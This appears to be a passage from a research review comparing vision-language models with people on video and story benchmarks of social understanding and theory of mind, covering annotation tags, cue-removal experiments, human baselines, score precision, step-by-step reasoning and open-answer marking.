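| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.9% → 88.9% | 35.6% → 42.0% | 31.1% → 37.6% |
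| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 87.0% → 91.5% | 43.6% → 59.8% | 37.1% → 57.3% |

The largest model improved most on beliefs (16.2 points) and next actions (20.2 points). The smaller gains on beliefs are less certain because the test portion has only about 235 belief questions. Random corrections had little effect, so the direction of the correction matters.

However, the visual correction alone hardly helped with beliefs. It added 0.3 points for LLaVA-Next-Video, nothing for the small Qwen model and 1.7 for the large one. The reasoning correction alone added 6.4, 5.0 and 7.3 points, in the same order. With both corrections, the large model gained 16.2 points, much more than the two separate gains combined, so the visual correction may be useful once the reasoning is also corrected. For goals, the visual correction alone raised LLaVA-Next-Video's score by 11.7 points.

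The reasoning correction comes from comparing right answers with wrong ones, so it could partly reflect patterns in how the options were written. Some evidence against this is that corrections calculated on EgoToM also raised the small Qwen model's score on MMToM-QA's belief questions from 47.0% to 64.3%, although those questions have a different format and come from a simulator. Applying the corrections while the model answers without the video would be a more direct check, because any gain that remained could not be due to better use of the picture.

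## What do the tags for face, body and speech show?

MoMentS tags questions that depend on a face, a body or a voice. These tags seem to offer a way to tell whether the gain from video comes from reading expressions or just from identifying characters.

The three tags are "Facial Expressions or Gaze", "Body Language" and "Speech-related". Annotators could add any of them to a question if they thought viewers needed that kind of cue to understand the interaction. Tagging was optional, so if a tag is missing, the annotator may have decided that the cue didn't matter or may not have considered it.

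The sample item about the woman taking down sticky notes has only the body-language tag. A speech tag would have been reasonable too, since viewers probably learn about the illness and fears mentioned in the answer options at least partly from dialogue. The question already mentions the most obvious movement, taking down the notes. The film can add how she does it, but her face might show her mood as clearly as her hands do. Another annotator could easily have chosen different tags, and because Villa-Cueva and colleagues had one annotator per question, nobody knows how often two people would agree.

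The speech tag is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the words, the tone of voice or both. Villa-Cueva and colleagues found that video added little to a transcript on speech-tagged questions, and took this as confirmation that these questions rely on text. That makes sense if the tag refers to words, but if it refers to tone, video would add little because neither the transcript nor the frames contain the cue.

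MoMentS gives a glance at the door and a forced smile the same tag, so even a clear result for that tag wouldn't show which of the two cues models can read. *Mind the Motions*, the body-language test by Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025), uses finer labels. It distinguishes 222 types of nonverbal cue and pairs them with psychological interpretations that people have checked.

### Gains by tag

The table shows how much frames helped with each kind of question when models saw only the focused window. The last column shows how much accuracy dropped when models got the full window instead, which leaves only about seven frames for the relevant scene. The bottom row comes from the benchmark's overall results, averaged over nine, three and eight models respectively.

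| Questions | Frames added to transcript | Frames added to sound | Drop with the full window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body language | +7.9 | +8.1 | 3.7 |
| Facial expression or gaze | +6.5 | +6.8 | 2.0 |
| Speech | +3.6 | +6.3 | 1.8 |
| All questions | +6.1 | +8.4 | 2.7 |

When models had the transcript, face-tagged questions gained only 0.4 points more from frames than the average question did, although they should gain the most because a transcript contains no faces. When models had the sound, face-tagged questions gained 1.6 points less than average. Body-tagged questions gained 1.8 points more than average with the transcript and slightly less than average with the sound.

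The bottom row may cover different models from the other rows, because Villa-Cueva and colleagues don't specify whether the gains by tag include the two large video models. Without those two, the overall gain with the transcript would fall from 6.1 to 5.7 points, and the gain on face-tagged questions would be 0.8 points above it. For sound, the gain on tagged questions would be even further below the overall gain if the right comparison is the 11.5 points implied by the gains by ability.

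A more serious problem is that the paper has no row for untagged questions and doesn't report how many questions have each tag. The average over all questions includes the tagged ones, which hides part of any difference. If a share f of the questions has the face tag, and the gains are g for those questions and G for all questions, the gain for the rest is

(G − f · g) / (1 − f)

With the transcript, the gain is 6.1 points across all questions and 6.5 points on those with the face tag. If half the questions have the tag, the gain on the others is 5.7 points, a difference of 0.8. If 80% have it, the gain on the others is only 4.5 points, and the difference grows to 2.0. Knowing how many questions have the tag would let us calculate the actual difference and estimate how much of it could be due to chance.

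The drop with the full window is further evidence that models made little use of faces. Expressions can be brief, so losing most of a scene's frames should lower scores on face-tagged questions more than on others. But those scores fell less than average, perhaps because the models had not been using many expressions even with all 64 frames. Scores on body-tagged questions fell more than average, which fits their larger gain from video. The body-language tag therefore seems somewhat better than the face tag at identifying questions where these models use the picture.

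Some untagged questions probably need the picture for something no tag covers, such as identifying a character or an object. To understand why a woman didn't protect herself from a man who came up behind her, a viewer has to see where the two were standing. Frames could easily help more with such questions than with ones about a subtle expression. An annotator may also be right that a face matters even though a model can answer the question from the transcript alone.

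A model that recognises an expression must still connect it with the right person and the right words. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on recordings of group games and everyday conversations. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, matched a line of dialogue to the right participant in 69% of cases and to the right visible person in 67%. It did much worse at following whom people were talking to. When a speaker switched from addressing the person wearing the camera to addressing someone else, it identified the change only 14% of the time. A model with this weakness would struggle with a film question that depends on whom a character is looking at while speaking.

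### Removing a cue

A tag records which cues an annotator thought a viewer needed. To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers have to remove or change it and see whether the model's answers change. People's own accounts of the cues they use are a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge from short clips whether two people already knew each other. The judges then reported which visual, vocal, verbal and interactional cues they had attended to, but these reports rarely predicted how accurate the judges had been.

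Most ways of removing a cue from a film also remove something else:

| Change to the film | Cue it removes | What else it may affect |
|---|---|---|
| Mute the sound and withhold the transcript | Words and tone of voice | Background sounds; subtitles may still show the words |
| Blur the faces | Expression and gaze | Who each character is, and whose lips are moving |
| Hide the bodies | Posture and gesture | Objects in people's hands |
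| Flatten the pitch and loudness of the voices | Much of the tone | How natural the speech sounds |
| Filter the speech until the words are unintelligible | Words | Some of the tone |

Blurring faces would be the most useful of these for MoMentS, as long as the experimenter also labeled each character in the frame. Otherwise, accuracy might drop because the model could no longer identify the characters. To check whether blurring itself lowers accuracy, the experimenter could make a second version of the film with blurred patches of the same size elsewhere in the frame.

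The experimenter should make the same change for every question, whatever its tags, and then calculate

E = (accuracy with faces − accuracy without faces)<sub>tagged</sub> − (accuracy with faces − accuracy without faces)<sub>untagged</sub>

If E is clearly positive, the tags identify questions on which the model uses faces. If E is near zero, either the model ignores faces or the tags are wrong, and only a test with human viewers can show which. If blurring the faces made people do much worse on the tagged questions but hardly affected the model, the model would be missing a cue that people use. If people did just as well with the faces blurred, either the tags would be wrong or the same information would be available elsewhere in the scene.

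Animation gives an experimenter more control than film. *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used motion capture to record 86 mimed actions, then varied the character, background and viewpoint while keeping the movement the same. If a model recognises an action in front of one background but not another, its answer depends on more than the movement. Both open and commercial models did much worse than people. The test covers only action recognition, but researchers could use the same method to change an animated character's smile to a frown while keeping the rest of the scene the same.

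### What can models understand from mime?

Mime has no speech to edit out, and its performers intend their movements alone to tell the story. Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025) collected 101 mime videos from YouTube, averaging about four and a half minutes, and wrote 806 questions about them for *MimeQA*. They excluded videos that had no plot, were too hard to follow, or contained song lyrics or spoken explanations. A second person who hadn't seen the video before answered each question to check the official answer.

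Models had to write their answers, and GPT-4o judged whether these meant the same as the official ones. It agreed with a human marker on 92% of 352 sampled answers. The table shows the results for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the seven models.

| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Pro, question only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with video | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined objects and activities | 4.4% | 28.4% | 89.8% |
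| Intentions | 10.8% | 31.6% | 87.3% |
| Emotions | 19.5% | 43.7% | 83.9% |
| Sequence and cause of events | 12.2% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Theory of mind | 32.0% | 54.7% | 93.3% |
| Social judgment | 25.3% | 51.7% | 80.5% |
| Memory across the video | 13.0% | 39.0% | 76.6% |
| All questions | 15.5% | 38.3% | 86.0% |

On MimeQA, video added 22.8 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, so the model clearly used the picture, but it still scored nearly 48 points below people. This gain isn't directly comparable with the six-point gain on MoMentS, where the models were older, had a transcript and chose from four options. The open models in the two tests are more alike, and those tested on MimeQA gained 1.0 to 6.9 points from video. On social judgment, however, video lowered InternVL 2.5's accuracy from 43.7% to 33.3%.

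Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the theory-of-mind questions, even though it usually couldn't tell what the mimes were pretending to hold or do. This is partly because these questions are easier to guess. Questions about the whole video often include background information, since they don't refer to a particular moment, and the model answered about a third of the theory-of-mind questions correctly from the wording alone. The score is fairly uncertain because there are only about 75 theory-of-mind questions.

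In one video, surgeons use their phones during an operation and leave one inside the patient, who dies. Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked about the surgeons' behaviour and answered that they were acting professionally. This answer ignores what happens in the video, though it would be a sensible guess about surgeons in general.

Li and colleagues also tested whether text in the videos and their titles helped the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.8% on videos that contained meaningful text, such as a sign announcing the topic, and 31.8% on the others, but the videos with text may have been easier to follow for other reasons. Adding titles to the same videos gave a cleaner comparison. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 20.1% to 24.3%, with the largest gain on questions that require remembering the whole video. A title such as "The Lost Child" (an invented example) would reveal what the story is about before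 the model had interpreted any gestures.

Low scores on mime don't prove that models would fail to read an actor's face in a film. Mimes exaggerate their movements and handle imaginary objects, which few film characters do. A model could misread a mimed rope and still recognise a look of contempt.

Training results are only weak evidence that the skills differ. Training Qwen2.5-VL on Social-IQ 2.0, whose videos are full of talk, improved its accuracy on MimeQA by 0.4 points, while training it on other MimeQA questions improved it by 3.5 points. Training on MimeQA improved accuracy on Social-IQ 2.0 by 1.2 points, about as much as training on Social-IQ 2.0 itself (1.0 points). Li and colleagues conclude that what the model learned from mime transfers well. But the results varied by two or three points between repetitions of the training, so gains of about one point are hard to distinguish from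 no gain.

### Seeing a cue and using it

A model can fail on a face-tagged question because it misses the expression, or because it recognises the expression but doesn't use it. An example from MimeQA shows how researchers can distinguish these failures. A man lifts two imaginary children onto his shoulders and then juggles them. Gemini 1.5 Pro misinterpreted the gesture as holding a trapeze and got the next event wrong. When Li and colleagues mentioned the children in the question, the model answered correctly, so in this case it could follow the story once it was given the meaning of the gesture.

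Converting gestures into words automatically worked less well. Li and colleagues ran an action-recognition program on 30% of the questions' videos and gave its labels to Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy on imagined objects rose from 2.3% to 7.0%, a difference of only about two questions, while accuracy on theory of mind fell from 52.2% to 34.8%, a difference of only about four. The program could recognize only 60 actions, and some of its labels were badly wrong, such as "nausea or vomiting condition" for a quarrel.

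In *Can Agents Read the Room?*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of words on a larger scale. Models played characters in 240 scenes based on the sitcom *Friends*, with generated pictures of the group and of each character's face. In one scene, Chandler says he is fine but looks unhappy, and Monica should respond to his mood. In one condition, each model received the pictures directly. In the other, it first wrote a description of the expressions and gestures, then used this description to decide what to do.

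Other models judged how well the characters adjusted to each other's signals. The average score was 31.2 out of 100 with the pictures and 49.6 with the descriptions, and all seven models did better with descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most, from 34.1 to 71.8. Each model wrote its own descriptions, so it must have been able to extract some useful information from the pictures. The models seem to have used this information less when they didn't have to put the cues into words.

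The scoring may exaggerate this effect, because the judges also read the characters' private thoughts. A model that has just described Chandler's face is more likely to mention it in Monica's thoughts, and a judge might reward the mention even if her behaviour hardly changed. The descriptions made much less difference to whether characters achieved their social goals (75.2 compared with 73.6).

A similar test would be easy to run on MoMentS. The model would describe the characters' expressions in the focused window before seeing the question, then answer it. If this helped mainly with face-tagged questions, the model could already recognise expressions but hadn't been using them. If the descriptions were wrong, the problem would be recognising the expressions. The captions that de Vries and colleagues tested don't show which explanation is right, because a separate model wrote them and they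 weren't specifically about faces.

### What do people gain from voice and picture?

The best direct comparison of people and models comes from FriendBench. It uses 20-second clips of 96 pairs of people, and half of the pairs already knew each other. All the pairs discussed the same kind of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic revealed almost nothing about their relationship. Girard and colleagues recruited about 90 people for each of three conditions and tested 26 models. Random guessing would score 50%.

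| Who judged | Transcript | Sound | Sound and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50.0% | 56.6% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of people | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Sound improved the average person's accuracy by 6.5 points, and the picture added another 4.5, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 6.8. The best model did no better with the picture than with sound alone, and Girard and colleagues conclude that the strongest models underuse visible behaviour.

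The evidence about models is less clear than the table suggests, because its two scores of 66.7% belong to different models. Gemini Pro had the best score with sound, and Gemini Flash had the best score with sound and picture. Comparing each model with itself gives mixed results. The comparison should also account for bias, since most of these models answered "strangers" much too often. Girard and colleagues therefore report a measure of how well each model distinguishes the two kinds of pair:

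d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of familiar pairs that the model labels familiar, F is the share of strangers that it labels familiar, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means the model can't distinguish familiar pairs from strangers.

| Model | Accuracy, sound → sound and picture | d′, sound → sound and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 63.5% → 66.7% | 0.76 → 1.12 |
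| Gemini Pro | 66.7% → 57.3% | 1.21 → 0.77 |
| Gemini, "thinking" version | 55.2% → 58.3% | 0.26 → 0.62 |
| Muse Spark | 57.3% → 54.2% | 0.67 → 0.44 |
| Muse Spark, "high" version | 53.1% → 53.1% | 0.25 → 0.42 |

By this measure, three of the five models improved when they got the picture. There were only 96 clips, so Gemini Flash's gain in accuracy amounts to three more correct answers, and Gemini Pro's loss to nine fewer. The results support the weaker conclusion that people as a group benefit reliably from the picture, while models show no consistent benefit.

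Earlier psychological studies, which Girard and colleagues review, also found that people can learn about relationships from one channel alone. Viewers could tell friends from strangers in silent video, and listeners could from brief audio. In a 1988 study by Joann Montepare and Cynthia Vega, people who heard one side of a phone call could tell better than chance whether the speaker was talking to a close or a casual male friend. The listeners relied on the way the speaker talked more than on the words. In a 2022 study by Robin Dunbar and colleagues, people could still judge the quality of a relationship after the researchers digitally removed the words from the speech.

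These studies are about relationships, and the ranking of channels on FriendBench may not apply to thoughts and feelings. The words in FriendBench are uninformative by design, whereas film characters often say what they want or believe. Human scores on MimeQA show that movement and expression can be enough to convey intentions and emotions, at least when a performer intends them to.

For film, there is no evidence yet of how well people would do on MoMentS without both picture and sound. Villa-Cueva and colleagues gave their three viewers both. Separate groups could read an accurate transcript, listen to the sound, watch without sound, or watch with sound. If the face tags are right, the groups with only the transcript or the sound should fall further behind the group with both picture and sound on face-tagged questions than on the rest. The existing sample of 100 questions would be too small,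 because each tag might cover only a few dozen of them.

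## How do models score beside people?

People did much better than models when Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested both on MoMentS in 2025. Three people averaged 86.3% after watching each film up to the moment asked about. The best model, LLaVA-Video 72B, scored 67.7% with the focused window and 66.0% with the full window. Models with seven or eight billion parameters that received the picture and the transcript scored between 43% and 56% with the focused window, and between 38% and 53% with the full window.

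These are all open models from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap of about 20 points applies to that generation, not today's. GPT-4o later scored 70.7%, but there appear to be no published MoMentS scores for the leading models of late 2026.

The small models did worst on percepts and beliefs. Villa-Cueva and colleagues published the scores for each ability only as a plot, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. The plot covers only small models, so it is unclear whether the 72B model had the same weaknesses.

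### What the three viewers' answers show

On the random sample of 100 questions, the viewers scored 87%, 85% and 87% individually and 91% by majority vote. The paper reports the average as 86.33 ± 1.15, where 1.15 is the standard deviation of the three scores. These three people therefore did about equally well, but the 1.15 doesn't measure how much the average might change with other questions or other viewers.

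Two viewers chose the same option 80% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur even if everyone guessed, and a statistic called Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With four options that people use about equally often, Pₑ is 0.25, so κ = (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.73. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Villa-Cueva and colleagues call 0.73 substantial.

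*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement kappas between 0.75 and 0.81 for three trained annotators who labeled characters' motives in stories told through images. The MoMentS viewers agreed nearly as well, although the two tasks have different formats.

The correction is probably too small because it assumes that people without any information would choose at random. But two people who had read only the question and options would often find the same option most plausible. If they agreed on 40% of the questions, the same calculation would give a kappa of 0.67.

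The published totals also show how the viewers' disagreements were distributed. The three viewers gave 259 right answers in total, and at least two were right on 91 questions. Given 80% agreement, all three must have been right on 69 to 75 questions, and exactly two on 16 to 22. So on roughly a fifth of the questions, one viewer disagreed with an official answer that the other two accepted. That viewer may have missed something or had a different but reasonable reading, and the totals can't show which.

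The score of a model that answers each question once should be compared with the single-viewer score of 86.3%. The 91% is a panel's score, so it should be compared with the result of a vote among several models. A model that scored well above 91% would agree with the annotators more often than the viewers did as a group. This could be because it understood the films better than the viewers did, but it could also be because it had picked up the annotators' habits.

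### How precise are the scores?

The standard error of a percentage measures how much it would typically vary from one random sample of questions to another. For a share p of n questions,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The majority vote of 91% on 100 questions has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. The standard error of the viewers' average is slightly smaller, about 2.5 points, because averaging evens out individual mistakes. LLaVA-Video 72B's score of 67.7% on all 2,335 questions has a standard error of 1.0 point. A model that gets half of the 222 non-literal questions right has a standard error of 3.4 points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

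The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but MoMentS has about 14 per film. A bad transcript can spoil many answers about the same film, and so can one misunderstanding of the plot. A model that doesn't realise the woman is ill may get both the sticky-notes question and the journey question wrong. If ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two questions about the same film, and m is the number of questions per film, the standard error becomes

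SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Nobody has published ρ for MoMentS, so the table shows several possible values. The last column assumes five non-literal questions in each film that has any. Each annotator worked on particular films and covered only two or three abilities, so the non-literal questions probably cluster in some films.

| Correlation within a film (ρ) | Standard error, all 2,335 questions | Standard error, 222 non-literal questions |
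|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

If answers to questions about the same film have a correlation of 0.2, a model's overall score is nearly twice as uncertain as the simple formula gives. Two models that differ by three points might then be equally good, although comparing them question by question would be more precise. The human scores are hardly affected, because a random sample of 100 questions will rarely include more than two about the same film.

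The 2025 gap is far too large to be due to chance. With the full window, people scored 20.3 points higher than LLaVA-Video 72B, with a 95% range of about 15 to 26 points, allowing for a correlation of 0.1.

Uncertainty in the human baseline will matter more as models get closer to it. If a new model scored 84%, nobody could tell whether it was worse than the average viewer, as good or slightly better. Reducing the human standard error to one percentage point would take about 1,200 questions with one viewer each. It would be easier to publish every model's score on the 100 questions people answered, so that both face the same mix of easy and hard ones. More viewers would also help, because three are too few to give a good estimate of how much viewers differ.

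### Newer models on other tests

Three other tests compare more recent models with people, and their results point in different directions.

*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,455 multiple-choice questions about 2,792 clips of social interaction from TikTok and YouTube, which average 32 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 61.7% on the original videos. It scored 85.1% on visible facts, 60.5% on predictions of what would happen next or in different circumstances, and only 54.3% on emotions, intentions, attitudes and relationships.

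Testing people on the whole set would have cost too much, so three crowdworkers answered 200 questions that models had most often got wrong. They scored 74.4%, compared with 45.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for GPT-5.1.

This 29-point gap is almost certainly larger than the gap on the full benchmark. Kong and colleagues chose questions that models had got wrong, which guarantees low scores for models but not for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% on the subset, about 25 points below its overall score. The selection may have affected Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 less, because they are not in the main results, but models tend to fail on the same questions.

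Some errors also came from caution. GPT-5.1 often refused to draw conclusions about people from their appearance, although the human viewers readily did so. Such a refusal lowers the score even if the model noticed the same details as the viewers.

In *Read the Room*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) republished the R³-VQA questions as R³-Bench. They conclude that leading models still fall far short of people, particularly in consistent reasoning over several steps. The 2025 preprint, *R^3-VQA*, breaks down the scores of older models. GPT-4o scored 89.9% on events, against 92.0% for people, but trailed them by 7 points on beliefs, 12 on intentions and 22 on emotions.

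On the illustrated stories of *CoMMET*, the best models scored higher than people. The questions are open-ended, and a story counts as right only if every answer about it is right. When the text contained everything needed to answer, Claude Opus 4.7 got 92.5% of the stories right, GPT-5.4 got 88.0% and people got 81.0%. When the answer depended on a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 got 62.5%, GPT-5.4 got 53.7% and people got 52.0%.

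According to the paper, adults sometimes overthought the stories, which follow a test designed for children, or overlooked details. The human sample also seems to have been very small. People's scores in the four categories of picture-dependent stories are consistent with 26 correct answers out of 50 in total, which would give a standard error of 7 points. Claude Opus 4.7's lead of 10.5 points on those stories could therefore be due to chance. Its lead on the text-complete stories is more convincing, because the human percentages there are consistent with a sample of about 120.

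The table compares the best model with people on each test.

| Test | Best model | Model's score | People's score | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoMentS, full window | LLaVA-Video 72B | 66.0% | 86.3% | Old models; people answered only 100 questions |
| SIV-Bench, hard subset | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.5% | 74.4% | Questions chosen because models failed them |
| *R^3-VQA*, generated questions | GPT-4o | 83.1% | 90.9% | Old models |
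| *R^3-VQA*, human-written questions | GPT-4o | 53.8% | 80.1% | Old models; questions chosen because Gemini 1.5 Pro failed them |
| *CoMMET*, text-complete stories | Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.5% | 81.0% | Still pictures; stories based on a children's test |
| *CoMMET*, picture-dependent stories | Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.5% | 52.0% | Still pictures; apparently only 50 human attempts |

People have their largest leads on two tests that selected questions models had failed. The only test on which models lead uses short, explicit stories with still pictures. Film is harder because a viewer has to find the relevant moment and follow fast changes in expression. The CoMMET results therefore don't show that current models would match people on MoMentS, but they make it risky to assume that the 2025 gap remains.

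Percentages from different tests are also not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.0% on MovieGraph-ToM and 61.7% on SIV-Bench. Much of such a difference can come from how plausible the wrong answers are. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when the wrong answers were well made.

The abilities that models find hardest vary by test. Small models did worst on percepts and beliefs in MoMentS, while GPT-4o did worst on emotions in R³-VQA. In SIV-Bench, models were weakest on relationships, often mistaking a boss and an employee for colleagues. Most models there were better at saying what would happen in changed circumstances than at predicting what would happen next. But SocialReasonBench, which uses clips from narrative video games, found that eight models managed basic social understanding but had difficulty with questions about changed circumstances.

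The difficulty with percepts appears in at least some newer models. CoMMET also gave models a story from the original children's test, in which a girl asks her father for the large cookie, but from where he stands he can see only the small and medium ones. Asked which cookie he would pack, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the large one, although the father didn't know it was there. When told that he packed the medium one, they explained that the large one might be too big for a snack.

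### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which has helped a great deal in mathematics and programming. In the best direct comparison on social video, however, a model trained to reason first scored lower than one trained to answer immediately. De Vries and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni to answer immediately, using the same questions that HumanOmniV2's developers had used to train the same base model to reason first. On the hard split of IntentBench, the immediate-answer model scored 70.4% and HumanOmniV2 scored 66.9%.

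Direct answering was also faster, taking 1.2 seconds per question instead of 8.3. It might have benefited from learning patterns in the answer options, since training without any video also raises scores on this benchmark. But it also did better on two general audiovisual tests with questions from other sources, by 1.7 points on WorldSense and 6.7 on Daily-Omni, so such patterns are less likely to explain the whole difference.

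This comparison covers two ways of training one small model, so it does not show that reasoning is useless for social questions. Another reasoning model, AffectOmni, scored 85.4% on IntentBench's emotion questions, against 83.2% for direct answering, and the two tied on WorldSense. Larger models may also make better use of long chains of reasoning.

**Text-only tests.** *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with related non-reasoning models on three written theory-of-mind tests. The table shows three of the pairs, with the non-reasoning model first.

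| Test | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B, without → with reasoning | Qwen3-32B, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench (many mental states) | 76.3% → 80.1% | 67.4% → 72.9% | 75.4% → 77.5% |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 78.2% → 74.9% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 73.2% → 71.4% |
| HiToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 69.4% → 54.9% | 55.8% → 48.1% | 58.6% → 68.0% |

Reasoning helped all three pairs on ToMBench and hurt all three on ToMATO. Results were mixed on HiToM, which includes questions about what one person thinks another thinks a third believes. Gong and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% to 69.3% on HiToM when they raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest. They conclude that long reasoning itself hurts performance on complex questions of this kind.

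A limit on response length may be a simpler explanation for part of this. The researchers capped each response at 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) where they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Responses of that length are roughly at the limit, so the model may often have run out of space before answering. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. This could mean that shorter reasoning is better, or just that the model now always had space to answer.

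Prompting models to reason has improved some results on video questions. The preprint *R^3-VQA* tested a prompt that told models to analyse the characters' mental states and the causes of events. The prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 48.7% to 53.8% on the human-written questions, a gain of 16 correct answers, but only from 82.6% to 83.1% on the generated ones. It lowered the score of mPLUG-Owl3, an open model, from 69.2% to 36.8% on the generated questions.

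The preprint's most striking gain is GPT-4o mini's, from 64.6% to 74.4% on the generated questions when it received the prompt. Without the prompt, however, it scored almost the same with and without subtitles, whereas subtitles raised many of the other models' scores by several points. The run labelled as having subtitles may therefore not have included them. If so, the prompted run was the first in which GPT-4o mini received the dialogue, and the gain may have little to do with reasoning.

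A more structured method did better in *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). People did substantially better than models on its benchmark of 646 videos. One common mistake was to treat displayed behaviour as real feeling. In one clip, a customer tells a shop employee that he is going to steal some shoes, and the employee stays friendly. A model that relies on the employee's manner will miss the employee's anxiety.

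The researchers' method makes the model list what happens in the video, then consider what those events mean to each character. Each conclusion has to cite an earlier observation or conclusion as support. On all five tasks, the model using this method beat every other model the researchers tested. But the steps follow the same theory of emotion as the benchmark's questions and answers, so the method may partly work by matching the expected form of an answer. It would need testing on questions written without that theory in mind, such as those in MoMentS.

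Villa-Cueva and colleagues suspect that reasoning won't help much until models receive better evidence. If a model has missed an expression or attributed a line to the wrong person, thinking for longer can't recover the missing information. Researchers could test this by giving a model accurate, hand-written notes on who said what and how they looked, then running it with and without reasoning. If reasoning helped only with the notes, the main obstacle would be the model's perception.

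## Do open answers and linked questions test more than multiple choice?

A multiple-choice mark doesn't show whether a model understood the scene, eliminated the other options or guessed. In the item about the woman and the journey, a model would get the mark for "white lie" even if it thought she was running off with a lover. An open question would expose that mistake and leave no options to eliminate, but someone would then have to decide which free answers count as right.

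*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) compared open answers with multiple choice on six general video benchmarks, none of them about theory of mind. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answered the same questions with and without the options. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, rated the free answers from 0 to 100, and a rating of at least 80 counted as correct. Separately, another model matched each free answer to the closest option. The table gives results for three of the benchmarks.

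| Benchmark | With options | Free answer, Claude as judge | Free answer, GPT as judge | Free answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |

On EgoSchema, Gemini's score fell 58 points without the options when Claude judged its answers, but only 7 points when a model matched those answers to the options. Most of the free answers were evidently close enough to the right option to distinguish it from the other four, but too incomplete or too differently worded for the judges to accept. Much of the 58-point drop therefore reflects strict marking. On LVBench, matching recovered far less of the drop, so the options must have helped Gemini with more than the wording.

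The researchers also tested agents, which search a video in several steps before answering. When the agents saw the options only at the last step, they scored within 3.4 points of their usual result in all 18 comparisons. They seem to have used the options mainly to choose an answer, and hardly at all to decide where to look. A film test could similarly have the model write its own answer before it sees the options. The final choice would still be easy to mark, and the written answer would show whether the model had reached the right answer without the options.

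Small models may depend more on lucky guesses. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) tested three open models on the order in which characters' outfits appear in long videos. Their scores fell by 18 to 25 points when they had to describe the outfits themselves instead of choosing an answer, and none of their 151 free answers was fully correct. If the original questions had four options, guessing alone would have scored 25% on average, which could account for most of the drop.

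### Marking an answer claim by claim

*LF-VideoQA*, from November 2026, has 6,327 open questions about 94 feature films released in 2023 or later. One asks how Logan's trust in Wade has changed by a late scene in *Deadpool & Wolverine*. Wade promises early on that a powerful agency can repair Logan's ruined world, but later admits that he isn't sure. Near the end, Logan sees the agency decline to repair it, so no single scene contains the answer. On average, a question draws on 4.2 scenes spread over 23 minutes and has a 61-word reference answer.

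Language models built the whole benchmark from screenplays:

1. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, divided each screenplay into scenes and listed the events in each one, with the characters who took part and those who witnessed them. Subtitles supplied the times.
2. The same model went through the film scene by scene and kept a belief record for every character. It noted what the character saw, was told and inferred, which of their beliefs were false and which they later revised. It also noted what they thought other characters believed.
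3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used parts of these records to write a question, a reference answer and a rubric, the list of claims for marking.
4. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked each claim against the screenplay, removing unsupported claims and rewriting those that were only partly supported.

The belief records make it possible to ask about false beliefs deliberately. In *Sinners*, Sammie sees Stack with Mary in a back room and tells the others that Stack is busy. Three of them believe him, and each learns the truth at a different moment, depending on what they see. Questions about who believes what in that scene are much like those in the Sally-Anne test.

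A rubric has two kinds of claim. A complete answer must include every core claim. It may leave out a context claim, which gives background, but must not contradict it. GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge, labels each claim as asserted, contradicted or omitted. If C is the set of core claims, A the set of all claims the answer asserts and X the set of all claims it contradicts, the scores are

recall: R = |A ∩ C| / |C|

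precision: P = |A| / (|A| + |X|)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

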